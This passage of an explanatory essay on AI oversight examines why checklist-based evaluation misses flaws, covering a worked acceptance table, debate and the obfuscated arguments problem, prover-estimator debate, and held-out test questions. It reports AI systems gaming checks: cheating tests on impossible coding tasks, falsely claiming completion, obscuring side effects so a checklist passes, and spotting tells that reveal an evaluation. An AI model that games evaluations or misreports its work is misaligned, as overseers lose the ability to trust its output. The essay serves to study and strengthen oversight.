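Suppose that, before training, 200 of 1,000 summaries have a flaw that the list covers, and another 50 have only a flaw that the list doesn't cover. The manager catches 80% of the first kind and none of the second, and never rejects a sound summary. Training then removes 90% of the flaws that the list covers. The table shows two possible outcomes.

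| | Before training | After, with unlisted flaws unchanged | After, with unlisted flaws three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a listed flaw | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Summaries with only an unlisted flaw | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Summaries the manager accepts | 840 | 984 | 984 |
| Flawed summaries among those accepted | 90 (11%) | 54 (5%) | 154 (16%) |

In the middle column, training against an incomplete list has halved the share of bad summaries that get through. In the last column, it has made things worse, perhaps because the system learned to mention each side effect only in a paragraph that no patient would understand. The manager accepts 984 summaries in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the acceptance rate which has happened.

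Gunjal and colleagues' training results may fall somewhere in between, because the advantage of rubrics was much larger on a test marked by rubric than on science questions with known answers. Some of the difference may be due to the subject matter. Still, a developer who saw only the rubric scores would have greatly overestimated the method's advantage on the science questions.

Programming gives a more blatant example. Programmers check code with automatic tests, each of which amounts to a question about whether the code gives the right result in one situation. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are an extreme case because an honest system can only fail them, but any question that a system can't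 satisfy honestly puts it in the same position.

A list can also have gaps because its author thinks of the mistakes a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so few people would think to put it on a checklist. They add that models can pick up on clues too subtle for a human reviewer to look for.

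### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a complete list of questions may not be enough if the system defends its work with a long argument. In 2020, after experiments with debate, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. One side could argue for a false conclusion through many steps that each looked plausible. The other side might be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to say which step had failed.

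For example, quick tests can show that a thousand-digit number isn't prime without revealing its divisors, and finding a divisor can take impractically long. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that the number is prime, split the possible divisors into a million ranges, and say that each range contains no actual divisor. Nearly all of these statements are true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't point to it. Under factored evaluation, a million judges could each examine one range and find nothing wrong.

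The same thing happens with ordinary uncertainty. If an argument has 50 independent steps and each is 98% likely to be right, every judge who looks at one step will reasonably approve it, but the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being sound.

Rejecting all long arguments would solve the problem, but it would also exclude the honest ones, and the work is split up so that long arguments can be judged. Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, is a more promising reply. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

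This lets the honest side express doubt even when it can't identify the flawed step. In the 50-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 98% chance of being correct. Each estimate is hard to dispute, but the small doubts together are enough to undermine the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, but only for stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The 50-step argument isn't stable, since raising the probability of each step from 98% to 99.9% raises the probability that all 50 hold from 36% to 95%. The method can therefore establish a true claim only if somebody can find a stable argument for it, and nobody knows how often that is possible for the questions overseers care about. It also needs a person who judges the last small claim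 correctly.

### Looking beyond the list

The simplest remedy for a gap is to end the form with an open question such as "Is anything else wrong?" The fault-tree experiment is discouraging, though. It included an open category, "all other problems," but when the first three branches were removed, students put less than a third of the missing causes there. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A developer could follow this advice by having overseers write down their own worries before they see the list, so that the listed flaws don't draw their attention away from other problems. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI output, but the step takes only a few minutes.

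Keeping an overall verdict alongside the answers gives the overseer another chance to object. The manager might pass the summary on all four questions but still not want to rely on it, which would be a reason to send it to an expert. But an overall verdict doesn't reliably reveal omissions. Asgari and colleagues' main model judge missed them in the security reports. If the developer also rewards the system for good overall verdicts, the system will learn to make a good impression.

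The best of these checks for a system trained against the list is to score it on questions it hasn't seen. A developer could write 40 questions, use 20 in training and hold back the other 20. If the system's score rises from 70 to 90 on the training questions and from 70 to 88 on the held-back questions, it has probably improved. If its score on the held-back set only reaches 72, most of the gain came from learning to satisfy the particular questions used in training. The developer can make this comparison without knowing the correct verdicts, but the two sets of questions must be about equally hard.

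The held-back questions become less useful if the developer keeps changing the training until the system does well on them, because they then shape the system almost as directly as the first 20. There is also a problem if one person writes all 40 questions and never thinks to ask whether a trial stopped early. The system can then do equally well on both sets while never mentioning early stopping. Someone else should write the second set, preferably a person who knows drug trials and hasn't seen the first set.

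Bowkis and colleagues discuss a different approach, in which the developer trains the system only on tasks that people can check and relies on good behavior carrying over to the harder ones. The system then has no faulty answers on the harder tasks to exploit. But the developer has to predict how the system will behave on those tasks and can't measure it directly, because people can't check them.
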